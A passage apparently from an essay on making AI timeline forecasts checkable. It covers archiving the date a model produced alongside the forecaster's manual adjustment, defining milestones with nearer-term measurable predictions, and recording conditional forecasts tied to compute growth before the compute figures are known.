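- **Adjustments made by hand.** Lifland's December 2025 median was more than a year later than his model's output. A rerun can test the output, but not the adjustment, so the archive needs both dates and the reason for the difference.
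- **The target and the steps towards it.** The forecaster should define the milestone and predict some results that will be measurable within a year or two, together with what each would imply for the final date.

A judgmental forecaster has no code to archive and rerun, but can record a few conditional forecasts. Someone who gives a milestone a 40% chance by 2030 could add that the chance would be 25% if training compute grew only twofold a year and 55% if it grew sixfold. Once the actual growth is known, the matching forecast shows what the forecaster would have predicted with the right input. The conditional forecasts have to be recorded before the compute figures arrive, because a forecaster who makes them afterwards already knows which one would look best.
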